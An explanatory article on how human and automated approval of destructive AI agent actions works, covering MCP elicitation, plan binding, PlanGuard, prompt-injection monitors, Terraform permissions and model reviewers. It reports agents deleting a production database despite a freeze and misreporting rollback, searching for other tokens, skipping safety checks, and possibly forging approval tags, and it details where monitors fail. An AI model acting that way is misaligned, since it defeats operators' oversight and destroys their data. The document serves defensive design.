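Client support is growing. The same guide, whose author last checked the clients on August 10, 2026, lists Cursor and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio among those that can show forms. Cursor has done so since August 2025. On the day the new revision was released, Anthropic announced in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that it was adding support across its Claude products. A client that supports only an older revision can't receive an `input_required` result, so a server that works with both kinds of client has to check which revision the client supports before sending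 one.

### When the client answers by itself

A client can also declare support for elicitation and never show the question to anyone. Under the specification, the client gathers the answer "from the user or other sources", and the elicitation rules recommend user approval controls (a "should") but do not require them.

The sample client in the Python documentation answers every question with "accept" and a fixed value, in this example a region for a new database. According to the documentation, the developer's own user interface belongs in a similar function. A developer who adapts the sample for a deletion tool and forgets to add the interface gets an agent that confirms every deletion without asking the user. A client could also pass the question to the model and send back the model's answer.

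Encrypting `requestState` protects what the server wrote there, but it doesn't show that a person approved the deletion, because the client writes the answer in `inputResponses`. The server receives the same "accept" whether a person clicked a button, a script supplied the answer, or an agent with a shell and the right credential wrote the whole request.

Elicitation is still clearly better than giving the model a confirmation token. The model can't answer a question that the client shows to the user, even if it has classed the disk as unused. The developer has to trust the client's code, but that code is easier to inspect and test than a model's behaviour.

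MCP also has a URL mode, in which the server sends the user to a web page and the client never receives what the user enters there. The specification describes it as a mode for passwords, payments and other sensitive steps, but a hosting provider could also use it to ask users to approve deletions. The "accept" from the client then means only that the user agreed to open the page. The server gets the actual decision from its own website, where it can require the user to log in, so a client that accepts automatically can't approve the deletion. Cursor supports only forms, according to the August list, so its users would need another way to approve deletions.

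## Whether approval of an exact plan adds protection

A saved plan or a confirmation token can tie an approval to one exact operation. Most agents have only an instruction to ask first or a yes/no question from the client. Exact approval takes extra work to build, so it is only worth having if it prevents accidents that the simpler methods don't.

### Five premises

Suppose a developer approves the deletion of vol-01 and vol-02, the two leftover test disks. That approval protects the customer database on vol-03, and anything else of value, only if five things are true:

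- The developer saw a true account of what the deletion would do.
- The developer judged that account correctly.
- The deletion that runs is the one in the account.
- Nothing that mattered to the decision has changed since.
- The agent could not have supplied the approval itself.

If one of them fails, the other four may not help. A careful developer with an accurate preview still loses the database if the agent then sends a different identifier.

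| Premise | Instruction | Confirmation prompt | Bound plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| True account | No | Shows the call, but often not its effects | Depends on what the preview includes |
| Correct judgement | No | No | No |
| Same operation | No | Yes, for the call it is holding back | Yes |
| No relevant change | No | No check, though the wait is usually short | Yes, as far as the recorded version goes |
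| Approval from outside the agent | No | Yes, if the client really asks a person | Only if the approval arrives by a route the agent can't use |

Binding approval to an exact plan contributes to two rows, "same operation" and "no relevant change". None of the three methods ensures that the approver judges correctly, and whether approvers read what they approve is a separate question.

### The Replit deletion

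In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent on Replit, an app-building platform. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted a live company database. Tom's Hardware reports that he asked whether it had done so "without permission during a code and action freeze", and that the agent said yes.

A freeze on code and actions covers every destructive action, unlike the git rule in the PocketOS case. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, reports that the agent ignored explicit instructions. Better wording would probably not have helped, because no program outside the model enforced the freeze.

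An instruction to ask first can also fail to protect the data even when the model follows it. Suppose the model asks "May I delete the old test disk?" and the developer types "yes". That answer is only text in the conversation, so the next tool call can still specify any disk.

According to Fortune (2025), the agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. (The OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, describes the data loss as permanent.) An approver who relies on the agent's description of a deletion could be misinformed in the same way before it happens.

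Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", in a post that NDTV reproduces. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a "planning-only" mode. Separate databases protect more than Lemkin's freeze could, because an agent with access only to the development database can't delete the production one, whatever the model generates. But a user who wants the agent to make one particular change in production still needs some form of approval.

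### How far a confirmation prompt goes

A confirmation prompt already ties the user's approval to a specific call. For example, the client holds a call to `delete_volume` with the argument "vol-02", asks the user, and then sends that same call. The agent can't switch the target to vol-03 after the user approves. For a single call with a clear target, approval of an exact plan therefore adds only a better preview and a version check.

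The prompt protects less when the text of the call doesn't determine its effect. A user who approves `make migrate` or `terraform destroy` approves an exact command, but what the command deletes depends on a script or a state file. The prompt also works poorly when a colleague has to approve the operation the next morning, because the client would have to keep the call waiting overnight.

Many clients also let the user tick a box to stop being asked about a tool. The user then approves the tool in general, which is much weaker than approving a specific call.

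### Approving a tool and approving a call

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares these two kinds of approval mathematically. In a prompt injection, the model follows an instruction contained in an email or a web page as if it came from the user. In Dongol's analysis, a trusted planner fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any such content. A trusted program called a monitor then allows or denies every call.

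Reading the inbox needs no approval. For other calls, the two monitors work like this:

```
Tool approval    a = true or false
  the user approves        a := true
  the agent calls t(x)     if a = true:  allow, a := false
                           otherwise:    deny

Call approval    a = approved arguments, or ⊥ for none
  the user approves v      a := [v]
  the agent calls t(x)     if x = a:     allow, a := ⊥
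                           otherwise:    deny
```

Both approvals are good for one call. Only call approval compares the arguments.

In Dongol's example, the plan is for Alice's agent to read an email, get her approval for a reply, and send only that reply. The agent's memory also contains private data. An attacker's email tells the model to send that data, and the model tries to do so after Alice has approved her reply but before the agent has sent it. With tool approval, the monitor allows the message containing the data because Alice has approved the next use of `Send`. The attacker gets the data, and Alice's reply is never sent because the first message used up her approval. With call approval, the monitor compares the private data with her reply, finds a difference and denies the call. Her reply then goes out as planned.

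To turn this into a proof, Dongol needs a definition of a leak that doesn't condemn every useful agent. An assistant that answers meeting requests discloses the user's calendar on purpose. Dongol therefore compares the real agent with a reference agent, which has the same plan and the same monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted content:

```
Runs r1 and r2 leak the difference between secrets s1 and s2 if
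    Sec(r1) = s1   and  Sec(r2) = s2
    Act(r1) = Act(r2)        the attacker does the same in both
    Obs(r1) ≠ Obs(r2)        but observes something different

The agent is relatively secure if, whenever two of its runs leak
(s1, s2), two runs of the reference agent also leak (s1, s2),
from the same starting memory and trusted inputs.
```

An injection may thus make the agent reveal only what the attacker could have learned from the plan anyway. The verdict depends on what the attacker can observe:

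| | Attacker sees the messages and their order | Attacker also sees when each step happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tool approval | Leaks | Leaks |
| Call approval | Secure | Leaks |

The "secure" verdict covers every injected instruction to use `Send`, as long as the model eventually stops obeying them. Under that condition, every reply Alice approves eventually goes out, and nothing else does. Dongol wrote the proofs with help from Claude Code, but Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a proof, checked them all.

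Even with call approval, an attacker who can time the agent's steps may learn whether the private data equals the approved reply. That reveals far less than the data itself would.

The result is encouraging for deletions but doesn't strictly cover them, because Dongol studies leaks and excludes injections that make an agent act without revealing anything. Malicious deletions usually involve the excluded kind. The monitor's rule is still easy to apply to deletions. If the developer has approved "vol-02", a request to delete "vol-03" fails the comparison, whether it came from an attacker or from the model's own mistake.

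A real tool server would need a stricter rule than the example's, which requires approval only for `Send`. It would also have to compare the requested operation with the approved one, as a server does when it checks a confirmation token against its record.

Two of Dongol's assumptions often fail in practice. The first is that every call passes through the monitor, but an agent with a shell can bypass a monitor in a tool server. The second is that the plan exists before the agent reads untrusted content, but coding agents usually choose each call as they go. Dongol also assumes that the reply Alice approves is right, so the analysis doesn't address mistakes in it.

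### Making the account true

Binding approval to an exact plan does little good if the approver saw a false description of it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that operate a web browser. Confirmation prompts for these agents often take their wording from a button's label or the model's summary, and a malicious web page can influence both.

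Their card uses neither. When the agent is about to submit a form, trusted code reads the destination, recipient, amount and any file from the form itself. The browser shows these values in its own interface, where the page can't change them, and "Deny" is the default choice. The card warns of elevated risk if the user's instruction didn't mention the recipient or the amount, or if the user only asked the agent to read something.

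After the user approves, the browser compares the recipient and amount in the outgoing request with the approved ones, ignoring differences in spaces and capital letters. If either differs, the browser stops the request and shows a new card.

Irshad and colleagues tested 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks with five models, in 293 trials:

| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Prompts per legitimate task |
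|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Prompt based on the page's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |

In these trials, a program stood in for the user. With the ordinary prompt, it refused only when the label named an alarming action that wasn't part of the task. With the card, it refused everything marked as elevated risk. The 0% therefore shows that the warnings and the final comparison worked on these attacks, but not that people would heed the warnings. Irshad and colleagues say that a study with real users is still needed. The 72% still shows how little a prompt achieves if the user believes a false label.

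The warning rules suit payments better than deletions. "Delete the unused volumes" is a request to change something, and a deletion has no recipient or amount to compare. Under the published rules, deleting vol-03 would therefore count as low risk and need only a light confirmation. Irshad and colleagues expect the card could also show file paths and API addresses, but they haven't tested this. Even then, the card would be useful only if it showed more than the identifier "vol-03".

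### The European payment rule

Banks in Europe already have to bind approvals in this way. Under a 2018 EU regulation, a customer who makes an online payment often has to confirm it with an authentication code. Article 5, which calls the binding "dynamic linking", requires the bank to tell the payer the amount and the payee and to make the code specific to both, so that changing either invalidates the code. The bank must also protect the displayed information against tampering, so the rule covers whether the payer sees the correct details as well as whether the payment matches what they approved.

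The regulation doesn't require a specific technology, and its introduction (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures among the options. A signed confirmation token would work on the same principle, but it would be tied to the disk instead of the payee.

The payment rule has no equivalent of the version check and hardly needs one, because paying Alice €50 means much the same tomorrow as it does today. A disk, by contrast, can gain new data between the approval and the deletion.

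The EU is replacing its payment laws. The member states' ambassadors approved the new package in April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). Clifford Chance (2026) expected most of it to apply from the first half of 2028.

### A second plan as a check

A system can also approve an agent's actions by comparing them with a plan that the agent didn't make. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) has a separate language model write this plan from only the user's instruction and the list of tools. The planner never reads the emails or web pages that the agent reads, so an instruction hidden in them can't influence it.

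PlanGuard then checks every call the agent tries to make:

1. If the tool and its arguments exactly match an entry in the plan, the call runs.
2. If the plan doesn't include the tool at all, PlanGuard blocks the call.
3. If the tool is in the plan but the arguments differ, another model decides whether the difference is harmless. It sees the user's instruction, the plan, the call and the agent's stated reasoning.

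Gong and Deng tested this on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 prompt injection cases, using DeepSeek-V3.2 throughout. To make the agent easier to attack, they told it to execute any command it found in a tool's output.

| | Attacks that succeed: direct harm | Attacks that succeed: data theft | False alarms: direct harm | False alarms: data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.90% | 88.67% | – | – |
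| Exact matching only | 0% | 0% | 27.00% | 38.01% |
| Full PlanGuard | 0% | 0% | 0.97% | 3.28% |

Overall, PlanGuard cut the success rate of attacks from 72.8% to 0%, with false alarms in 1.49% of harmless cases.

These are very good numbers, but they are stronger evidence about calls to the wrong tool than about calls with the wrong target. The test set has 17 tools for the users' tasks and 62 for the attacks, so most attacks probably need a tool that isn't in the plan, and a simple comparison of names blocks those. Gong and Deng call the result a deterministic defence. That is true of the exact matching, but when only the arguments differ, a language model decides, and it reads reasoning from an agent that may already have followed the injected instruction. They discuss attackers who target this step but report no test of it.

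PlanGuard would not reliably protect vol-03 either. The planner receives the user's request to delete unused volumes but not a list of existing volumes, so its plan can't contain the right identifiers. The agent's call to delete vol-03 would use an expected tool with an argument the planner couldn't have predicted. The model that decides whether to allow the call would then be given the agent's reasoning, "no server is using this disk", which is true and sounds reasonable.

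### A selector or a list

Some tools accept a description of their targets instead of identifiers. Suppose an agent calls an imaginary `delete_volumes` tool on Monday evening with the filter "unattached". The preview lists vol-01 and vol-02, and the developer approves. On Tuesday morning an engineer detaches vol-03 to move it to a bigger server. The agent then makes the second call with the same filter. If the token covers only the arguments, the call matches what the developer approved, and the server deletes all three volumes.

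The server should therefore preview the filter's matches as a list, bind the approval to that list and delete only the items on it. The payment rule treats batches the same way. *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*, an answer from the European Banking Authority, says that the bank must link the code to every payee, and that adding, removing or changing an account number must invalidate the code.

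Invalidating the approval after a removal is usually stricter than necessary for deletions, because the agent could still delete vol-02 if somebody had already deleted vol-01. It matters when the two disks hold copies of the same archive and the developer approved deleting vol-02 only because vol-01 would remain. If a colleague then deletes vol-01, the agent has approval to delete the last copy, although vol-02 itself hasn't changed. A version check on vol-02 alone would miss this, so the plan has to record that the approval also depends on vol-01.

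### Values that nobody knows yet

Gong and Deng illustrate a gap in PlanGuard with a user who asks an agent to "pay the bill in the email". The planner can confirm that the request calls for a payment, but not the amount or the recipient, because those are in the email, which it is not allowed to read. A Terraform plan similarly leaves blank the values that the cloud provider sets later.

When the final amount of a card payment isn't known in advance, as with a hotel stay, the payment rule ties the code to the exact amount the customer agrees to have blocked on the card. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) argued that the final amount should be allowed to exceed the authenticated one without a second authentication if the customer had agreed to this and could reasonably expect the increase. The European Banking Federation raised the same problem in a question recorded in EBA's *Dynamic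 linking*.

A tolerance makes sense for money because paying €52 instead of €50 is only slightly worse. Disk identifiers have no such scale, and deleting vol-03 instead of vol-02 means deleting the wrong disk.

With deletions, the missing value is more often the result of an earlier step. Suppose the plan is to create a bigger disk, copy the customer database onto it and delete the old disk. The deletion is safe only if the copy is complete, and a developer who approves all the steps at once can't know that yet. The agent can stop after the copy and request a new approval for the deletion. Or the plan can include a condition that the server checks before deleting the disk, such as both disks having the same checksum (a short value computed from all their data). This needs only one approval, but the developer has to choose the right condition in advance.

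### A plan with 200 changes

A hash can bind an approval to 200 changes as well as to two, but 200 changes are much harder for a person to read. EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* addresses whether a payer must be made aware of every payee in a large batch, and answers that the payer should be able to check the list "should the payer wish to do so". The authentication code is therefore bound to every payee even if the payer has read none of the names.

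A server might simplify a long plan by binding the approval to a summary, but then details missing from the summary could change without invalidating the approval. The batch rule, as worded, carries this risk. It ties the code to the total amount and the payees but doesn't mention the amount for each payee, so a batch that pays Alice €100 and Bob €900 would still match if the two amounts were swapped. A bank can bind the individual amounts as well. A tool server should do the equivalent, such as binding the approval to a list of files, because "Delete 200 files from this folder" doesn't specify which 200.

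The preview can be short even if the approval covers the full list. If 197 changes only edit labels and three delete disks, the agent can put the deletions in a separate plan, so the developer has only three lines to read carefully. A program can find the deletions, for example by searching for `delete` in Terraform's JSON output.

If the server checks every version only at the start of a long plan, a colleague can still change the last disk while the server is deleting the others. The server should check each target again immediately before deleting it.

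### A wrong plan carried out exactly

Suppose the plan lists all three disks and the developer approves it without noticing the name "customers-prod". The token is genuine and hasn't expired, the arguments match, and the disk hasn't changed since the preview, so every check passes and the server deletes the live customer database.

Binding can't prevent this because it checks the deletion against the plan, not against what the developer wanted. Terraform's stale-plan check has the same limit. Protection has to come from something independent of the plan, such as a rule that forbids deleting production databases or an undo window like the one Railway introduced.

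An approval should also permit a deletion without obliging the agent to complete it. If the agent discovers halfway through that one of the disks is live, it should be able to stop. A server that starts the whole stored plan at once needs a way to cancel it.

### Does exact approval mean constant re-approval?

Developers may object that agents rarely do anything exactly the same way twice, so an exact approval would keep failing over trivial differences. Users would have to approve the same operation repeatedly and would soon stop reading the requests. PlanGuard raised many false alarms when it used exact matching alone, which seems to support this objection. In Gong and Deng's example, one model writes "last_week" and the other writes "lastweek".

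PlanGuard's false alarms are a poor guide to how often an approval tied to an exact plan would fail. PlanGuard compares the outputs of two models that never see each other's work, whereas a saved plan or a token involves only one version of the request. The developer approves what the agent wrote, and the server can run its stored copy. If the agent does have to repeat the request, it can copy the arguments from its first call.

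The Verifiable Action Card is a closer comparison because it binds the user's approval to the agent's own action. It interrupted the user slightly less often than the ordinary prompt and blocked no legitimate tasks. However, the tasks were short, and the simulated user never got tired.

Where wording does vary, the server can compare meanings instead of text. *CAVA* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents at run time, converts each action into a standard form, computes a hash of that form and attaches the approval to the hash. Two requests with the same effect then share one approval, and an agent can't get around a refusal by rephrasing its request. This works only if the conversion is correct. If the conversion treats "delete the disk" and "delete the disk and its backups" as the same action, a developer who approves the first also approves deleting the backups, which the preview didn't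 mention.

The remaining repeated approvals happen because the system has changed since the preview. Some are unnecessary, such as when a Terraform plan goes stale after an unrelated update. Checking a separate version for each target causes fewer of these than checking one serial number for the whole state. But if a colleague has restored a backup onto vol-02 since the preview, the developer should be asked again, because they approved deleting a disk that nobody needed.

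Binding approval to an exact plan can also reduce the number of prompts. If the client requires approval for every call, an agent that deletes 20 temporary files one at a time interrupts the user 20 times. If the agent lists all 20 files in one plan, the user approves once, and the agent can't use that approval to delete anything else.

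## Who must give the approval

An approval for exactly 20 files is worthless if the agent can give it, and worth little if the person who gives it hasn't read the list. Both problems depend on who the approver is. There are five candidates:

| Approver | What the approval shows | What keeps the agent from supplying it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The model still wants to go ahead | Nothing |
| The user in the session | Somebody answered the client's question | A client that accepts answers only from its own interface |
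| A second person | Someone other than the requester agreed | A login that the agent and the requester don't have |
| A fixed policy | The operation meets conditions written in advance | No permission to change the rule or the facts it reads |
| Another model | A model judged that the operation fits the user's request | A separate program that calls the reviewer and enforces its answer |

### When the agent approves its own request

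Self-approval means that the agent that proposed an operation can also approve it, as in Neon's Cline walkthrough. A preview may help the agent find a mistake, but the agent reads it with the same misconceptions it had when it made the request.

The agent also has a reason to approve its own actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI reviews the actions of its coding agent, Codex, and points out that an agent optimized to complete a task is under pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from an internal incident log. One agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other API tokens, much like the PocketOS agent. Another ran a deployment that failed a safety check, then tried again with an option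 that skips the check.

### One setting in Terraform's MCP server

HCP Terraform is HashiCorp's hosted service for teams. It stores the state, runs Terraform on its own machines, and divides infrastructure into workspaces. HashiCorp's MCP server, which became generally available in June 2026, lets an agent use the service.

Suppose the three disks belong to one workspace, and the developer has removed the two test disks from the configuration. The agent calls `create_run` with the run type `plan_and_apply`. HCP Terraform makes the plan and waits. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server reference*, this run type applies the plan "if approved", and by default the agent has no tool for approving it. A person has to open the run, see that Terraform will destroy two disks, and approve the plan.

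An environment variable on the server, `ENABLE_TF_OPERATIONS`, changes this. Its default is false. If somebody sets it to true, the agent gains these options, among others:

- `action_run`, a tool that can apply, discard or cancel a run;
- `auto_approve`, an option that approves and applies the plan automatically;
- `is_destroy`, an option that creates a plan to remove infrastructure.

With `action_run`, HCP Terraform still makes a plan and waits for approval, but the agent can now give that approval itself. With `auto_approve`, there is no pause for anyone to read the plan. An agent that reasoned like Grigorev's could create a plan to destroy a workspace's infrastructure and apply it with a second call.

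Whoever sets the variable is in effect approving every later plan without seeing it. Mikhalev (2026), who tested the server in *Terraform MCP server GA*, had no complaint about the code the agent wrote but objected that nothing recorded who had decided to let the agent apply changes to that workspace.

Leaving the variable at false doesn't make the server read-only. HashiCorp lists tools that change variables, add people to teams and give teams access to workspaces, and none of their entries mentions this setting. *Terraform MCP Is Useful. Apply Access Is a Different Decision* calls the setting "one lock on one door" and recommends an explicit list of allowed tools and a token with as few permissions as possible.

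### Separate permissions to plan and to apply

The token matters more than the setting because HCP Terraform checks it on every request, including those that bypass the MCP server. HashiCorp's *Workspace permissions* lists planning and applying as separate permissions. A user with the Plan role can start plans and read the state, but somebody with permission to apply has to approve the result. The role suits an agent because HashiCorp intends it for people who propose changes that others should approve first.

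| `ENABLE_TF_OPERATIONS` | Agent's token | Can the agent apply its own plan? |
|---|---|---|
| false | Plan role | No |
| false | Write role, which includes applying | Not through the MCP server, but it could send a request directly to HCP Terraform |
| true | Plan role | No, because the token lacks permission to apply |
| true | Write role | Yes |

In the second row, an agent with a shell only has to find the token, as in the PocketOS case. In the third row, the permissions are separate, so the approval still has to come from outside the agent even if somebody turns the setting on.

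This works only if the agent has its own token. According to a reply in the forum thread *Confused about TF Cloud Permissions*, a user's API token carries the sum of that user's team permissions. So if a developer who may apply plans gives the MCP server a personal token, the agent may apply them too. Adding the developer to a team with the Plan role doesn't remove that right, because the highest permission counts. The server's `get_token_permissions` tool lists what the token allows.

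An administrator's token is even worse, because workspace administrators can set permissions for other teams. An agent with such a token could grant its own team the right to apply.

### How users answer confirmation prompts

Separate credentials can ensure that a person gives the approval, but that person may not read the plan. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of confirmation prompts, then gave a figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

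Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one confirmation prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

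The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a model reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed.

They also got worse with repetition. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequences. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have worked fast and read little from the start, which could explain part of the drop. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

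Anthropic published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default on most of its paid plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. A developer whose customer database is at risk would probably catch more than 13.6%, though the study can't show how many more.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allow every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second instance of Codex without restrictions. A company may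 therefore believe that a person confirms every deletion when its developers have already turned off the prompts.

### How well people check a plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. This suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they find the dangers in them, since a developer may reject a plan just because they prefer a different design. Claude Code's plans also describe the intended work in prose, whereas a Terraform plan lists exact changes.

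*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an agent's plans. The 248 participants used an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated tasks, such as changing money and booking flights. Three of the tasks had correct plans and three had flawed ones.

The participants were in four groups. One could edit the plan before the assistant carried it out, another could check each action during execution, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. Every participant said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted an answer as right if the participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one.

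| Task | Assistant's plan | Right answers about trust, by group | Plan quality without editing (1–5) | Plan quality with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 11–27% | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 11–21% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| TV repair appointment | Flawed | 3–10% | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Alarm | Correct | 80–97% | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Flights | Correct | 82–90% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
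| Trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

Most participants trusted every plan, good or bad. Their average accuracy in judging plans was about 50% in each group, so being able to edit a plan or check its execution did not improve their judgment.

Editing improved only one of the three flawed plans and made all three correct ones worse. In the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from 89–95% without editing to 75–82% with it. For deletions, it is probably safer to let the approver strike a disk from the plan and have the server make a new one than to let the approver rewrite the plan by hand.

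Checking each action helped significantly in one task. The assistant often chose an itinerary for Japan that didn't match the request, and participants who could step in raised the share of correct results from about 5% to 23%, though more than three quarters of the trips were still wrong. Taking part in planning and execution also made the work more tiring and lowered people's confidence.

The results for flawed plans look somewhat worse than they are. He and colleagues counted a plan as flawed if it left out a detail that the assistant needed, but the assistant sometimes got the task right anyway. It completed 78% of the credit card payments correctly with no help, so it wasn't unreasonable for participants to trust that plan. The flaw in the currency plan, however, caused an error. The plan put two transactions into one step, and the assistant carried out only one of them. The plan mentioned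 both, so it looked complete to anyone who didn't know how the assistant would interpret it.

None of the tasks involved a deletion, and both the model and the participants' experience with agents are now dated. But newer models write more convincing plans, which doesn't make the remaining flaws easier to spot.

### Approval by a second person

A second person can stop a request when the requester is mistaken or somebody has taken over their account. AWS offers this as multi-party approval. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* distinguishes requesters, who ask for an operation, from administrators, who set up the approval process, and approvers, who vote. It works like this:

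1. The requester asks for a protected operation. AWS holds it and emails the approvers.
2. The approvers log in to a separate portal, read the request and vote.
3. If enough of them approve in time, AWS runs the operation automatically with the requester's permissions. Otherwise it rejects the request.

A team has three to 20 approvers, and at least two must approve. An agent can make requests without being able to approve anything, as long as its credential doesn't give it access to the portal.

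Someone who stole an approver's login could vote in that person's name, and so could an administrator who reset the approver's password. AWS (2026) closed this gap in February by requiring approvers to enter a six-digit code, which it emails to them when they vote and which expires after ten minutes. The code doesn't help if the agent can use both the approver's login and mailbox, and many people now let agents read their email.

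Administrators could also remove the approvers. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends keeping the approval team for an isolated backup vault in a different organization from the one that owns the data. The team must approve its own removal from a vault. AWS also advises that each user have only one of the three roles.

This is a strong design, but a developer can't use it to protect vol-03. The list of protected operations covers access to backup vaults, the import of certain payment keys, and the approval teams themselves, but not the ordinary deletion of a disk or database. AWS mainly uses the two-person rule to let trusted people reach isolated backups after something has gone wrong in the main account. In an accident like Grigorev's, it could help with recovery but wouldn't stop the deletion.

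Other products apply the rule to more operations, and small differences in their settings decide whether a second person is really involved:

- In NetBackup, a backup program, the rule can cover the expiry of backup images. According to Cohesity's *Multi-person authorization process with respect to roles*, a user can be both requester and approver but can't approve their own request.
- Snowflake, which hosts data for analysis, allows self-approval by default, as Classmethod reports. The default number of approvals is two, so a requester who is on the list of approvers needs only one other person. If an administrator lowers the number to one, the requester needs nobody.
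- North Pole Security, which makes security software, never lets an API key approve a request. But it has an option that lets requests made with an API key skip approval altogether.

North Pole Security's option is meant for automation that shouldn't have to wait for a person. For a company whose agents use API keys, it has the wrong effect, because an agent can go ahead with a protected operation at once while an employee who requests the same one has to wait for a colleague.

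A second person won't necessarily review the request better than the developer, because they usually know less about the task. Two approvers may also each assume that the other has checked. Approval takes longer too, so the target has more time to change before AWS runs the operation. AWS advises against multi-party approval for operations that can't wait or whose risk doesn't justify the overhead.

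### Approval by a fixed policy

A policy such as "never delete a disk labelled production" applies the same way at any hour, and a model can't get an exception by arguing for one. But it covers only the conditions that someone wrote before the plan existed.

A policy also fails if the agent can change the facts the policy checks. Mikhalev proposes protecting HCP Terraform with Sentinel, HashiCorp's policy language. His example blocks a run unless the workspace has the tag "approver-recorded". But HashiCorp's MCP server has a tool called `create_workspace_tags`, whose entry doesn't mention `ENABLE_TF_OPERATIONS`. If the token allows it, the agent can add the tag itself and forge the record of a human decision. The tag also belongs to the workspace rather than to one plan, so one genuine approval would cover every later deletion.

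A safer policy would check something the agent can't rewrite without changing the operation, such as the list of deletions in the plan. The agent must also lack permission to override a failed policy. HCP Terraform can grant teams this permission for its less strict policies.

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed policies with human approval. In its demonstration of CUGA, IBM's agent system, a user asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database. One policy blocks the request before it reaches the model. A reworded request gets past that policy, and the agent writes code to drop a database. Another policy then scans the code for sensitive tools and pauses until a person confirms.

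Checking the code works better than checking the request because rewording the request doesn't change which tool deletes the data. But an operator can set CUGA's pause to approve automatically, much like Terraform's `auto_approve`. In the published tests, one model's success rate on 27 insurance tasks rose from 75% to 100% with the policies, but the tests didn't measure how many harmful deletions the policies would stop.

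### Approval by another model

Anthropic and OpenAI have both replaced most confirmation prompts with review by a second model. The client sends the proposed action to the reviewer and enforces its decision, so the agent can't approve its own action. The agent can still try to influence the reviewer through what the reviewer reads.

Anthropic's auto mode limits this by showing the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. In tests, the reviewer did worse when it could see those too. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then reasons about the flagged actions.

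This protects the reviewer from persuasion and from instructions planted in a web page, but it can also hide what a deletion would destroy. In the disk example, the name "customers-prod" appears only in a tool result. The reviewer would see the user's request to delete unused volumes and the agent's request to delete vol-03, but nothing showing that the disk holds live data. Anthropic has since fixed one version of this problem. Before a command that could discard uncommitted code, the reviewer now also sees the current state of the repository.

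OpenAI's Auto-review applies only when Codex asks to leave its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work without approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way in four cases and asked the user in the other three. In manual mode, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

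The table shows how often the two reviewers make mistakes. An "overeager" action is one in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. The table also includes *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode whose figures appear in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions approved | Harmless actions refused |
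|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: 52 real overeager actions and 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode: 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Auto mode: the 1,053 commands in the study with testers | 11% | – |
| Auto mode: independent test with ambiguous requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Auto-review: invented overeager actions | 9.7% | – |
| Auto-review: invented prompt injections, including deletions | 9.8% | – |
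| Auto-review: requests that users had approved | – | 0.9% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

OpenAI's 0.9% counts a refusal as an error whenever the user had approved the request, but users approve nearly everything, so some of those refusals may have been correct. OpenAI's headline miss rate for prompt injections is 0.7%, but that covers only remote code execution and data theft. The rate rises to 9.8% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

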